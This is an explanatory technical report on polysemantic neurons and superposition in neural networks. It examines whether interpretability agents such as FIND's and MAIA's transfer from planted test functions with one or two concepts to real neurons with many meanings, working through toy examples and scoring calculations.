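# Polysemantic neurons and planted test functions: does an interpretability agent's success on one carry over to the other?

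## What are polysemantic neurons and superposition?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several apparently unrelated things. One small language model, for instance, has a unit that responds to both academic citations and Korean text. Such units complicate interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, because the simplest way to explain a network is to describe what each unit responds to. Even a mid-sized language model has hundreds of thousands of units, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers leave much of the work to other language models. Some of these are interpretability agents, which run experiments on a unit before describing it.

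Researchers test interpretability agents partly on planted functions, which are artificial units that the researchers wrote themselves, so they know the right descriptions. A planted function usually involves one or two concepts, but a real neuron may respond to many more. Whether success on planted functions carries over to real networks therefore depends a good deal on how many concepts each real neuron responds to and what causes this mixing.

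### Neurons, activations and labels

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output. It multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the neurons are in parts called MLP blocks. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation for every token.

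The nonlinear function is also the reason to expect single neurons to mean something. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which form a point in a 1,000-dimensional "activation space" with one axis per neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the function acts on each axis separately. This makes the axes special and gives training some incentive to line up meaningful properties with them. The residual stream, the running total that each block of a transformer reads from and adds to, has no special axes, so there is no reason to expect any one of its coordinates to mean anything.

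In this report, a concept is something a person can name, such as "road transport", and a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not it has a name. Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining it as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, which they admitted was slightly circular.

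To label a neuron, researchers usually run the network over a large collection of text or images, record the neuron's activation on each item, and sort the items from highest activation to lowest. A person or a language model looks at the first twenty or so, known as the top-activating examples, and guesses what they have in common. If they are all about buses, lorries and motorways, the label is "road transport". This takes little effort, but it doesn't check anything further down the list.

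Researchers have tested a few neurons much more thoroughly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. Among other things, they generated images that maximise a neuron's activation, rotated real images until one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started, and rebuilt the curve detectors with hand-set weights. They still could not rule out that some rare second kind of image also activates these neurons.

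### Two mixed neurons

*Zoom In* also describes the best-known polysemantic neuron, unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In images generated to excite it, Olah and colleagues saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that cats and cars share. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles, explains that if the neuron detected sleekness, for example, such images should also include snakes and ferrets, but only cats and cars appeared in experiments of this kind.

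The other example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a transformer language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. It is hard to think of a short label that would cover all four and exclude everything else.

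Neurons like these are polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists have long called the polysemantic kind of response "mixed selectivity". A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter definition of polysemantic, under which the neuron must activate strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation must affect the network's behaviour in connection with both.

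Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to follow a computation from one layer to the next. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately.

### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. Olah and colleagues thought they had found an example in InceptionV1. One of its middle layers has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They explained this as a way to save neurons, since later layers can still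 distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

For example, a layer with two neurons can store three features by giving each one a direction, which is the pair of activations the layer produces when only that feature is present. The directions could be (1, 0) for feature 1, (0, 1) for feature 2 and (0.7, 0.7) for feature 3. When several features are present, their pairs add up. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for feature 1 alone and 0.7 for feature 3 alone, and neuron 2 responds in the same way to features 2 and 3. If the three features are unrelated, both neurons are polysemantic.

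Later layers have to read the features back out of the two activations. The simplest way is to take a dot product, which multiplies each activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction and adds the results. For example, when only feature 1 is present, the reading for feature 3 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.7.

| Features present | Activations of neurons 1 and 2 | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 |
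|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 only | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Interference is the false signal that one feature produces where the network reads another, and every 0.7 among the readings is an example. It does no harm when only one feature is present. That feature reads at least 0.98 and the others at most 0.7, so a later layer can subtract 0.75 from each reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only the present feature above zero. This fails when features 1 and 2 are present together, because feature 3 then reads 1.4, more than it reads when it is actually present. A better way of reading the features would not help, because features 1 and 2 together produce (1, 1), and feature 3 alone would produce the same values at a strength of about 1.4.

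The overlap causes an error only when features 1 and 2 are present without feature 3. Suppose the features occur independently of each other. If each is present on half of all inputs, the error occurs on one input in eight. If each is present on one input in a hundred, it occurs on about one in ten thousand. A network that left out feature 3 altogether would miss it on one input in a hundred, so when features are rare, overlapping them causes far fewer errors than leaving one out.

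An overlap of 0.7 is also unusually large, because two dimensions leave so little room. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore, in principle, hold far more features than it has neurons, with only slight interference between any two features. That interference can still add up to a practical problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) came to see its effect on the connections inside a network as a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour in general, not just on one example.

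### What the toy models found

The two-neuron layer is a hypothetical example. To test whether training would produce such arrangements on its own, Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to draw and trained them on artificial data in which every feature was known. Each input was a list x of feature values. Each value was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then rebuild the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). This is harder than the two-neuron example because the network must recover each feature's strength as well as its presence. Training minimised the squared error, and the researchers gave some features more importance than others.

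With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

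The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were. The reason shows in its loss, which behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, Wᵢ is its direction, and the right-hand sum runs over all pairs of different features. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is the price of interference, and without a ReLU the network always pays it in full. With the ReLU, much of the price disappears. If only one feature is present and it pushes the reading of another below zero, the ReLU erases the error. A negative bias does the same for small positive errors, just as subtracting 0.75 did in the two-neuron case. What remains is mostly the cost of features that occur together, and sparse features rarely do.

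The hidden dimensions in these networks had no activation function, so they were not strictly neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another set, with ten features and five hidden neurons, and applied a ReLU to the hidden layer. When each feature was present about half the time or more, every neuron was monosemantic. When features were present between a fifth and half of the time, the three most important each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the other two in a kind of binary code, similar to the example above. When features were present 8% of the time or less, every neuron was polysemantic.

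A bigger toy network, with 100 features and 40 neurons, had to compute the absolute value of each feature, and its neurons also changed from pure to mixed. Many of them had one main feature with a large weight and one or more minor features with small weights. This matters a lot for labelling, because such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from the main feature, and the minor features show up only at lower activations. For example, neuron 1 in the two-neuron layer reaches 1 for feature 1 and only 0.7 for feature 3. Practically all of its top-activating examples would contain feature 1, so someone reading them would have little reason to suspect feature 3.

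In 2022, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was an open question how far these results hold for real networks. They expected real networks to show superposition and to contain both pure and mixed neurons, but were much less sure about the pentagons.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is a property observed in individual neurons, while superposition is a claim about how a whole layer stores its features. Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemanticity, but neurons can become polysemantic in several other ways. Many writers mistakenly treat the two as the same thing. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

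The simplest way a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition is rotation. Suppose two neurons represent two features, activations can be negative, and the features lie along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons. But neuron 1 activates for both features because the network has not aligned them with individual neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) mentions this as a separate cause of polysemanticity. It is easier to undo than superposition in one respect, because rotating the axes would recover both features exactly.

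Neurons can also become polysemantic because of how language models are trained. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models with no superposition, in some cases by letting only one neuron activate at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four features, A to D, of which exactly one is present in each text. Each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without any superposition. They conclude that the usual training objective of language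 models will generally favour representing many features ambiguously over representing a few cleanly.

Chance may also play a part. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. AISafety.info mentions work in which random starting weights alone leave a constant fraction of neurons polysemantic, with the fraction depending on the ratio of concepts to neurons. Some neurons may also only look polysemantic. A neuron that tracks a single concept people have no word for will seem to respond to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts and consider them underexplored.

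Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons, but only in narrower circumstances. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one feature. But superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. And even in a layer with superposition, some neurons can respond to only one feature, as in the toy networks that contained both kinds of neuron. Knowing that a layer has superposition is therefore not enough to determine what any one of its neurons responds to.

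### Looking for both in real language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to search for pure neurons and superposition in seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the input has some property, such as being in French. A sparse probe can use only a few neurons, and when limited to one, it finds the neuron that best tracks the property. The researchers probed for more than 100 properties.

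Gurnee and colleagues found heavy mixing of features in the early layers. They studied 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", which the models read as two tokens but which mean something different from their parts. For each term, they found many neurons that responded when the two words appeared together but almost never when either appeared without the other. On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. In one layer, three neurons responded to "social security" but also to many other things, some of them more strongly. The sum of the three activations picked out "social security" almost perfectly, because the other phrases that activated one neuron did not activate the other two. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

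Word pairs suit superposition particularly well because only one pair can end at any given token. Two pair features therefore never occur together, so the collision in the two-neuron example cannot happen. The weights also suggested superposition. The theory predicts that neurons in superposition have large input weights and large negative biases, and this pattern was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

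One early neuron in the smallest model also shows that top-activating examples can miss some of what a neuron responds to. It responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases, but over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who labelled the neuron from that list would have written something about German.

In the middle layers, by contrast, the probes found neurons that seemed to respond to one kind of text each: French, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. The Go neuron activated on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the word. When the researchers fixed a French neuron at zero in the smallest model, the model's prediction loss on French text rose by an average of 8%, while its loss on other text hardly rose. In the largest model, removing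 one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues nonetheless avoided calling any of these neurons proven monosemantic, for reasons that still apply. The French neuron also activates on French names in English text, which may or may not count as the same concept. A rare second meaning would not show up in a random sample, so researchers would have to search where they expect to find nothing. A high score can also mislead. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were so rare in the comparison texts that they barely affected the score.

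A probe that needs several neurons is ambiguous too. If no single neuron picks out athletes but a group does, the group may be in superposition, or each neuron in it may respond to just one sport. The study could sometimes tell these cases apart by checking which neurons were active together.

### Agents, labellers and scores

Searching for a neuron's unexpected meanings is slow, and Gurnee and colleagues expected AI to help. There are two main ways to use a language model for this.

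A one-pass labeller describes a neuron from a fixed set of examples, usually the top-activating ones, and runs no experiments. Given twenty Korean passages, it writes "Korean text". If the neuron also responds to HTTP requests but the set contains none, the labeller cannot detect this.

An interpretability agent chooses inputs itself, observes the unit's activations, revises its hypothesis, and then writes a description. An agent that starts with the hypothesis "vehicles" might try sentences about a lorry, a bus, a ferry and an aeroplane, see high activations only for the lorry and the bus, and narrow the hypothesis to "road transport". In principle, it could also find the neuron's other meanings if it happened to try the right inputs.

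For a planted function, researchers can compare the description with the known answer. A real neuron has no known answer, so they measure how well the description predicts its activations.

The detection score is how accurately a judge, usually another language model, can separate inputs that activate the unit from inputs that do not, using only the unit's label. Suppose a neuron responds to road transport and to chess, and its label is "road transport". The judge gets ten activating inputs, five about each subject, and ten non-activating inputs about neither. It accepts the five about road transport and rejects the other fifteen, so it is right on 15 of 20, a detection score of 75%.

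To compute the simulation score, a model reads the label and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each input, rather than only whether it will activate. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For example, the same neuron and label could be tested on four inputs, two about lorries, one about gardening and one about chess. If the model predicts activations of 9, 7, 0 and 0, and the real ones are 8, 6, 0 and 5, the score is about 0.79, even though the label misses one of the neuron's two meanings.

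## What do planted test functions contain, and what do they leave out?

When an agent describes a real neuron badly, it is hard to tell whether the agent ran poor experiments or the neuron has no short description. Planted functions remove most of this doubt because the researchers wrote the correct description before the test.

Early collections of test functions were small. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) reports 19 artificial neuron puzzles in earlier work by Bills and colleagues, and 54 modules with known topics in work by Singh and colleagues. Its own benchmark has more than 2,000 functions, though most have nothing to do with concepts. A thousand are numerical, and another thousand operate on strings, for example by reversing a word. Of the remaining 275, which imitate parts of a language model, 75 look up facts, such as a country's capital, and 200 imitate neurons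 that respond to one or two concepts.

### A neuron made from a prompt

Each of the 200 imitation neurons is a language model, Vicuna-13B, with a short instruction. The instruction tells Vicuna to answer 1 if an input word is related to a certain concept, such as road transport, and 0 if it is not. The activation measures how strongly Vicuna leans towards 1. If p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gives to the two answers, the activation is

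s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

which always lies between 0 and 1. For the road transport function, "car" produces 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41 and "airplane" 0.001.

Of the 200 functions, 140 have a single concept. These concepts come from the subject areas of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and range from physics and chess to Buddhism and the New York Times. The other 60 functions have the form "A or B", as in "time and duration OR winter sports". The researchers drew both concepts from the same list and told Vicuna to answer 1 if the word is related to either.

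To check that Vicuna follows its instructions, Schwettmann and colleagues had people list ten related words for each concept. These words produced an average activation of 0.85, against 0.08 for words from other concepts. A few functions match their concepts much less closely than these averages suggest. The hiking function gives only 0.38 to its own words, and one for "the relationship of an element to its class" gives 0.71 to random words, so even a perfect investigator might not recognise it.

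The agent can't see how the function works. In its prompt, it is encouraged to try a wide variety of words, told that the function may be selective for more than one concept, and asked to describe all of them. So if it misses a second concept, it does so despite a clear hint.

### Finding the first word that works

A second language model judges the description by using it to pick which of three words belongs to the function. The other two words belong to other functions. Given an accurate description of the Greek mythology function, for instance, the judge should choose "Athena" over "skiing" and "GPU". It does this ten times for each function, and the score is the share it gets right. A useless description should score about 0.33, because the judge would be guessing. The researchers trained a copy of Vicuna for this job and found that its scores for different functions had a correlation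 of 0.90 with people's scores.

Several language models were tested in three ways. In the first, the agent started with no example words. In the second, a one-pass labeller saw ten example words with their activations, two related to the function and eight unrelated, but ran no experiments. In the third, the agent started with the same ten words and could then run experiments.

| Model | Agent alone | Ten examples, no experiments | Agent started with the ten examples |
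|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

These scores overstate success because a useless description still scores 0.33. If every description were either perfect or useless, a score of 0.56 would mean that GPT-4 had solved about a third of the functions, and 0.89 would mean about five in six.

Two relevant words closed most of the gap, so GPT-4 could usually recognise a concept once it had some examples, but it had trouble finding them. Schwettmann and colleagues noticed that agents tend to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to the New York Times. They concluded that the agents were limited by how broadly they searched. In the table, GPT-4 scored 0.89 with the ten examples whether or not it ran experiments, so experimenting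 brought no measurable improvement on these functions. GPT-3.5 did gain a little from it.

In the published record of its work on the road transport function, GPT-4 tried 25 words in four rounds, narrowing its search as it went. The first round mixed animals and everyday things, and happened to include "car". The second was still varied, with words such as "love" and "sadness", but also included "bicycle" and "airplane". After that, nearly every word was related to transport. This is a sensible way to establish that the function responds to road vehicles but not to boats or helicopters, and the final description was correct. But if the function had been "road transport or chess", the agent would have written the same description and missed the chess half, because none of the 25 words has anything to do with chess.

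A second concept is harder to find than the first. Until the agent gets a high activation, it has good reason to search widely. Afterwards, it has a hypothesis to refine, which means testing similar words. Even the ten examples may not help much. Schwettmann and colleagues do not say whether, for an "A or B" function, the two relevant words came from the same concept or from one each. If both came from the same concept, the agent would still have to find the other by itself, whereas one word from each would nearly reveal the answer.

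FIND's best-known result is that the top agent failed to describe 48% of functions adequately. That figure covers the whole benchmark, so it is not the failure rate for neurons with one or two concepts. The benchmark also includes numerical and string functions, where GPT-4's code passed only 33% and 23% of the time, respectively.

### What half an answer earns

If the planted function is "road transport or chess" and the description mentions only road transport, the judge's score will depend on the ten test words. Suppose that five are about road transport and five are about chess. The judge should get the five road transport tests right. In the chess tests, none of the three words fits the description, so the judge has to guess and will be right about a third of the time. The expected score is

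(5 + 5/3) / 10 ≈ 0.67

This is a calculation, not a published result. It assumes that the split is even and that the judge has no useful information in the chess tests. Schwettmann and colleagues do not confirm the even split. In practice, a wrong answer might occasionally be about vehicles, which would mislead the judge and lower the score.

A score of 0.67 is halfway between guessing and perfection, which seems fair for a description that captures one of two concepts. But FIND marks any score above 0.33 in green as a success in its figures, so such a description passes easily even though it misses the other concept.

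The average also hides partial answers. Imagine an agent that describes all 140 single-concept functions perfectly but never names more than one concept for the other 60. Its average would be (140 × 1 + 60 × 0.67) / 200 = 0.90, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.89, though GPT-4 probably missed some single concepts and found some second ones. Separate scores for the two kinds of function would help distinguish these agents, but the researchers published them only as a bar chart without numbers, remarking that complex functions are usually harder than simple ones. It would be better still to count an "A or B" function as solved only if the description passes the tests for each concept.

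Another part of FIND provides direct evidence of this leniency. Some of the fact functions have a planted exception. One returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". GPT-4 almost always described these functions as if they had no exception, yet its descriptions scored slightly higher than those of functions without exceptions. Only two of the ten tests came from the exceptional region, and Schwettmann and colleagues suspect that the judge accepts vague or slightly wrong descriptions.

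They chose this judge because GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as equivalent when they asked it to compare each description directly with the right answer. Picking one word out of three is more sensitive to that kind of error. This test is good at catching labels that are too broad but much worse at catching incomplete ones.

### MAIA's planted neurons

The following year, much of the same team built MAIA, an agent for interpreting networks that process images (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). MAIA is a version of GPT-4 that can see images and write short programs that call a set of tools. One tool fetches from a large collection the 15 images that activate the unit most. Others generate a picture from a text prompt or edit an existing one, for example to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt. The tool for top-activating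 images largely solves the search problem in FIND, since the agent no longer has to find its first relevant input by chance.

Each planted neuron is built from an object detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names. The activation is the detector's confidence that the thing is in the picture, and a second program outlines where it is. The neurons come in three types. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Some respond to "A or B", such as an animal or a ship, and if both are present the activation is the average of the two confidences. The rest respond to A only when B is also in the picture, such as a dog with a leash. The paper gives the total as 85, but its appendix lists 88. Just over half of these (45) respond to a single concept and so don't test combinations, 24 have the form "A or B", and 19 depend on a second concept.

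Shaham and colleagues scored the descriptions by showing people the right answer and two competing descriptions, then asking which was closer. People preferred MAIA's description 73% of the time over one by MILAN, an older one-pass labeller that describes top-activating images. They preferred MAIA's description 53% of the time over one by human experts who had used the same tools, which is close to a tie. The experts had labelled only a quarter of the planted neurons, so the comparison with them covers roughly twenty neurons.

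A description can also win a contest between two descriptions when it is only half right. If the planted neuron responds to an animal or a ship, "animals" will easily beat "blurred textures" even though it omits the ship. The researchers give one overall percentage for each contest and do not separate the three types of neuron, so readers cannot tell how often MAIA named both concepts. Still, MAIA does about as well as experts, which suggests that for simple planted neurons, an agent's remaining mistakes are mostly ones that people make too.

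### MAIA's real neurons

For real neurons, Shaham and colleagues tested whether a label could predict activations. From each label, a language model wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron if the label were right, and seven that should not. The researchers pooled the prompts based on labels from MAIA, MILAN and the human experts. For each label, another language model then chose the seven prompts from the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst, and an image generator produced the images. If the label is good, the neuron should activate strongly on images from the best-fitting prompts and weakly on those from the worst-fitting ones.

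The pooling can catch incomplete labels. If MAIA labels a neuron "trains" but an expert labels it "trains or dogs", the pool contains pictures of dogs, and some of them may end up among MAIA's neutral images, where their high activations will count against its label. This works only if at least one method finds the meaning MAIA missed, because otherwise no picture of it enters the test.

The results for ResNet-152, an image classifier, vary a lot across the network. The experts again labelled only a quarter of the units.

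| Part of ResNet-152 | Units tested | MAIA, matching images | MAIA, neutral images | Experts, matching images | Experts, neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10 | 7.28 | 3.53 | 7.83 | 3.16 |
| Block 1 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Block 3 | 25 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 2.59 | 0.58 |
| Block 4 (the last) | 30 | 7.10 | 1.74 | 7.89 | 1.99 |

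In the last block, MAIA's labels clearly have some predictive value. In the second block, images that match the labels activate the units barely more than neutral images do. The data don't support the conclusion that polysemantic neurons caused MAIA's poor results in the early blocks, even though Gurnee and colleagues found the most mixing in the early layers of language models.

Early units in vision networks often respond to simple patterns such as edges, which are hard to describe and even harder to exclude from a picture. The curve detectors in *Zoom In* seem to have a single meaning, but almost any photograph contains some curves, so even a perfectly labelled curve detector could respond strongly to the neutral images. The gap would then be small because of the test rather than the neuron. In the first two blocks, even the experts' neutral images produced higher activations than their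 matching ones. The first layer should have the simplest patterns, yet it shows a clear gap, so the problem does not simply get worse towards the input. With only 10 to 30 units in each row, some of the variation may be noise.

Separating these explanations would require an independent measure of mixing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes one for vision networks. It checks whether the image patches that activate a unit most fall into distinct groups, whether the groups correspond to different types of object, and whether each group can have its own short description. By this measure, mixing varies with depth in the network. Comparing such a measure with MAIA's scores on the same units would show whether the units MAIA labels badly are the mixed ones, but nobody has done this yet.

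MAIA's good result in the last block needs some care, because CLIP-Dissect reached the same 7.10 on matching images without running any experiments, and its activations on neutral images were slightly lower. CLIP-Dissect is an older method that chooses a label with the help of a model trained to match images with text. MAIA did far better than CLIP-Dissect in some layers of DINO, another of the three networks in the study.

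In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave MAIA a more demanding test. They took 100 random units from a late layer of each of two image classifiers and had people mark which images contained the concept in the label. They then estimated the correlation between those marks and the unit's activations across the whole image collection, including the low ones. MAIA's average correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.19 for the best method, which searched for the single concept that best fitted the full range of activations.

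These results are compatible because MAIA's own test measures whether images that fit the label activate the unit, while the correlation also depends on whether anything else activates it. A label that names one of a neuron's five meanings could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second. Mixed meanings are only one possible cause of the low correlations. Oikarinen and colleagues partly attribute them to labels that are too specific, because methods such as MAIA focus on the images with the highest activations. The people who marked the images were also wrong about 13% of the time.

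### Following the highest activation

Shaham and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in MAIA, which they call confirmation bias. Sometimes MAIA generates an image that activates a neuron more than any image in the collection does. It may then treat this one image as defining the neuron, stop experimenting, and write a label that fits little else. In their example, MAIA wrote an overly specific label based on a single underwater picture. To reduce the problem, they let MAIA have the images described by a fresh copy of the model that has no record of earlier experiments. They say MAIA still needs human supervision to catch such mistakes.

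MAIA's prompt probably makes this worse. It includes an instruction to update hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than those in previous experiments. In the two-neuron layer from the previous section, neuron 1 responds less to feature 3 than to feature 1, so an agent that had already seen feature 1 and followed the rule strictly would ignore feature 3. The prompt also includes a note that a neuron may be selective for several unrelated concepts, and an instruction to list them joined by "OR". These instructions conflict whenever a second concept activates the neuron less than the first. The conflict mostly disappears with a planted "A or B" neuron because both concepts can produce similarly high activations.

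Agents of this type are still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives one a shortened version of the MAIA prompt, asks it to use one to three image prompts or edits per experiment, and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds. The agent must return a "specific visual concept" as its description.

### A planted "A or B" beside a real mixed neuron

Both benchmarks include "A or B" functions to imitate polysemantic neurons, with the often-cited cat and car neurons as the example. The functions reproduce the central difficulty that two inputs with nothing in common can activate the same unit. In other respects, they are much simpler than the neurons described in the previous section.

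The most obvious difference is the number of meanings. A planted function has at most two, while the best-known mixed neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* has at least four, and some of the early neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied respond to many unrelated phrases. *NeuronScope* (2026), which proposes a method for describing polysemantic neurons, argues that single descriptions of them become vague and general. An agent can stop once it has found both halves of an "A or B" function, but with a real neuron it can't tell whether it has found all the meanings or only the first two.

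Planted meanings are also designed to be roughly equal in strength. The instruction has Vicuna return 1 for either concept. But some concepts, such as hiking in FIND, produce weaker activations than others, so a few composed functions unintentionally respond more strongly to one concept. Mixed neurons in the toy models were often so uneven that their minor features did not appear in a list of top-activating examples. The same list for a planted "A or B" neuron will usually include both concepts, so a careful reader can identify them without an experiment.

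Planted functions leave out interference, since each exists on its own and shares no features with other units. Its activation on an unrelated word is usually close to zero, and a high activation nearly always means that a planted concept is present. In a layer with superposition, even a correct description of one neuron may be little help in understanding the layer. Three neurons together picked out "social security", but a correct description of any one of them would be a long list of phrases that does not show what the group does. Planted and real units also respond differently when two concepts appear together. MAIA's "A or B" neurons return the average of the two confidences, while in the two-neuron layer the contributions add up, so neuron 1 reaches 1.7 when features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength.

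Neither benchmark includes negative activations. FIND's values run from 0 to 1, and MAIA's planted neurons return a detector's confidence. Some real units often have negative activations. In the last DINO layer that Shaham and colleagues tested, even images that matched MAIA's labels had an average activation of −1.41, compared with −1.84 for neutral images. Strongly negative values may carry separate information, but MAIA is prompted only to find what activates a neuron most, so describing what causes those values would not help it in the test.

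Every planted meaning also has a name, because the researchers had to type it into a prompt. MAIA's names come from a collection of 60,000 human descriptions of real neurons, which makes the concepts realistic but leaves out whatever those people could not describe. For example, Shaham and colleagues note that their detector cannot imitate a unit that detects edges, or one that responds to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle tyres. The second case is a particular problem for a test of polysemantic neurons, because an agent that labelled such a unit "flowers or bicycle tyres" would have described one shape as two unrelated concepts. Neither benchmark could catch this mistake, because neither contains a unit of this kind.

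Context matters much less in the planted functions, too. FIND's imitation neurons take one word or short phrase as input, whereas a real neuron's activation on a token also depends on the text before it. A function of single words couldn't capture the neuron that activates on "return" only in Go code. MAIA's 19 conditional neurons are closer to real ones because they respond to one thing only when another is present. But they cover only simple contexts, where both things have names and are visible in the same picture.

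One difference makes the planted functions harder to interpret. FIND's agent, when it works alone, has no dataset to search, while researchers studying a real neuron can almost always collect its top-activating examples first. GPT-4's score of 0.56 therefore probably understates how well it would do with the usual tools.

Schwettmann and colleagues call FIND a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" capabilities. They say the ultimate test is whether a method produces useful insights about real models, which FIND does not measure. On that reading, a failure on FIND is more informative than a success. An agent that stops after finding one of two equally strong, nameable concepts is unlikely to do better with five unequal ones. If it finds both, it has still done something easier than interpreting a heavily mixed neuron.

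## How does a single-concept label fail on a neuron with several meanings?

Suppose a neuron in a language model responds to three unrelated subjects. Out of a million passages of text, 100 are about chess (meaning A) and produce an activation of 10, 500 are about road transport (B) and produce 6, and 1,000 are about cooking (C) and produce 4. No passage covers two of these subjects, and the activation on every other passage is zero. Real neurons are less tidy, but with this example we can calculate what goes wrong when a label names only one concept.

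### The label names only the strongest meaning

A one-pass labeller given the top 15 examples gets 15 passages about chess, so it outputs "chess". The neuron does respond to chess, but only 100 of the 1,600 passages that activate it (6%) are about chess. Those passages account for 12.5% of the total activation (1,000 out of 8,000). A longer list would not help much, because road transport first appears after the 100th example and cooking after the 600th.

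Some evidence suggests that real neurons separate their meanings by activation strength in this way. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 and a Llama model, different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different levels, with limited overlap. It also describes neurons on which the concepts overlap heavily. The top-activating examples of such a neuron are more likely to include several concepts, which gives the labeller a chance to notice that the neuron has more than one meaning.

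To get the simulation score of "chess", suppose a model predicts 10 for every chess passage and 0 for everything else. Nearly all the activations are zero, so the correlation is very close to the square root of chess's share of the squared activations:

√(100 × 10² / (100 × 10² + 500 × 6² + 1,000 × 4²)) = √(10,000 / 44,000) ≈ 0.48

The same calculation gives 0.64 for "road transport" and 0.60 for "cooking". The labeller therefore chose the worst of the three single-concept labels by relying on the top-activating examples.

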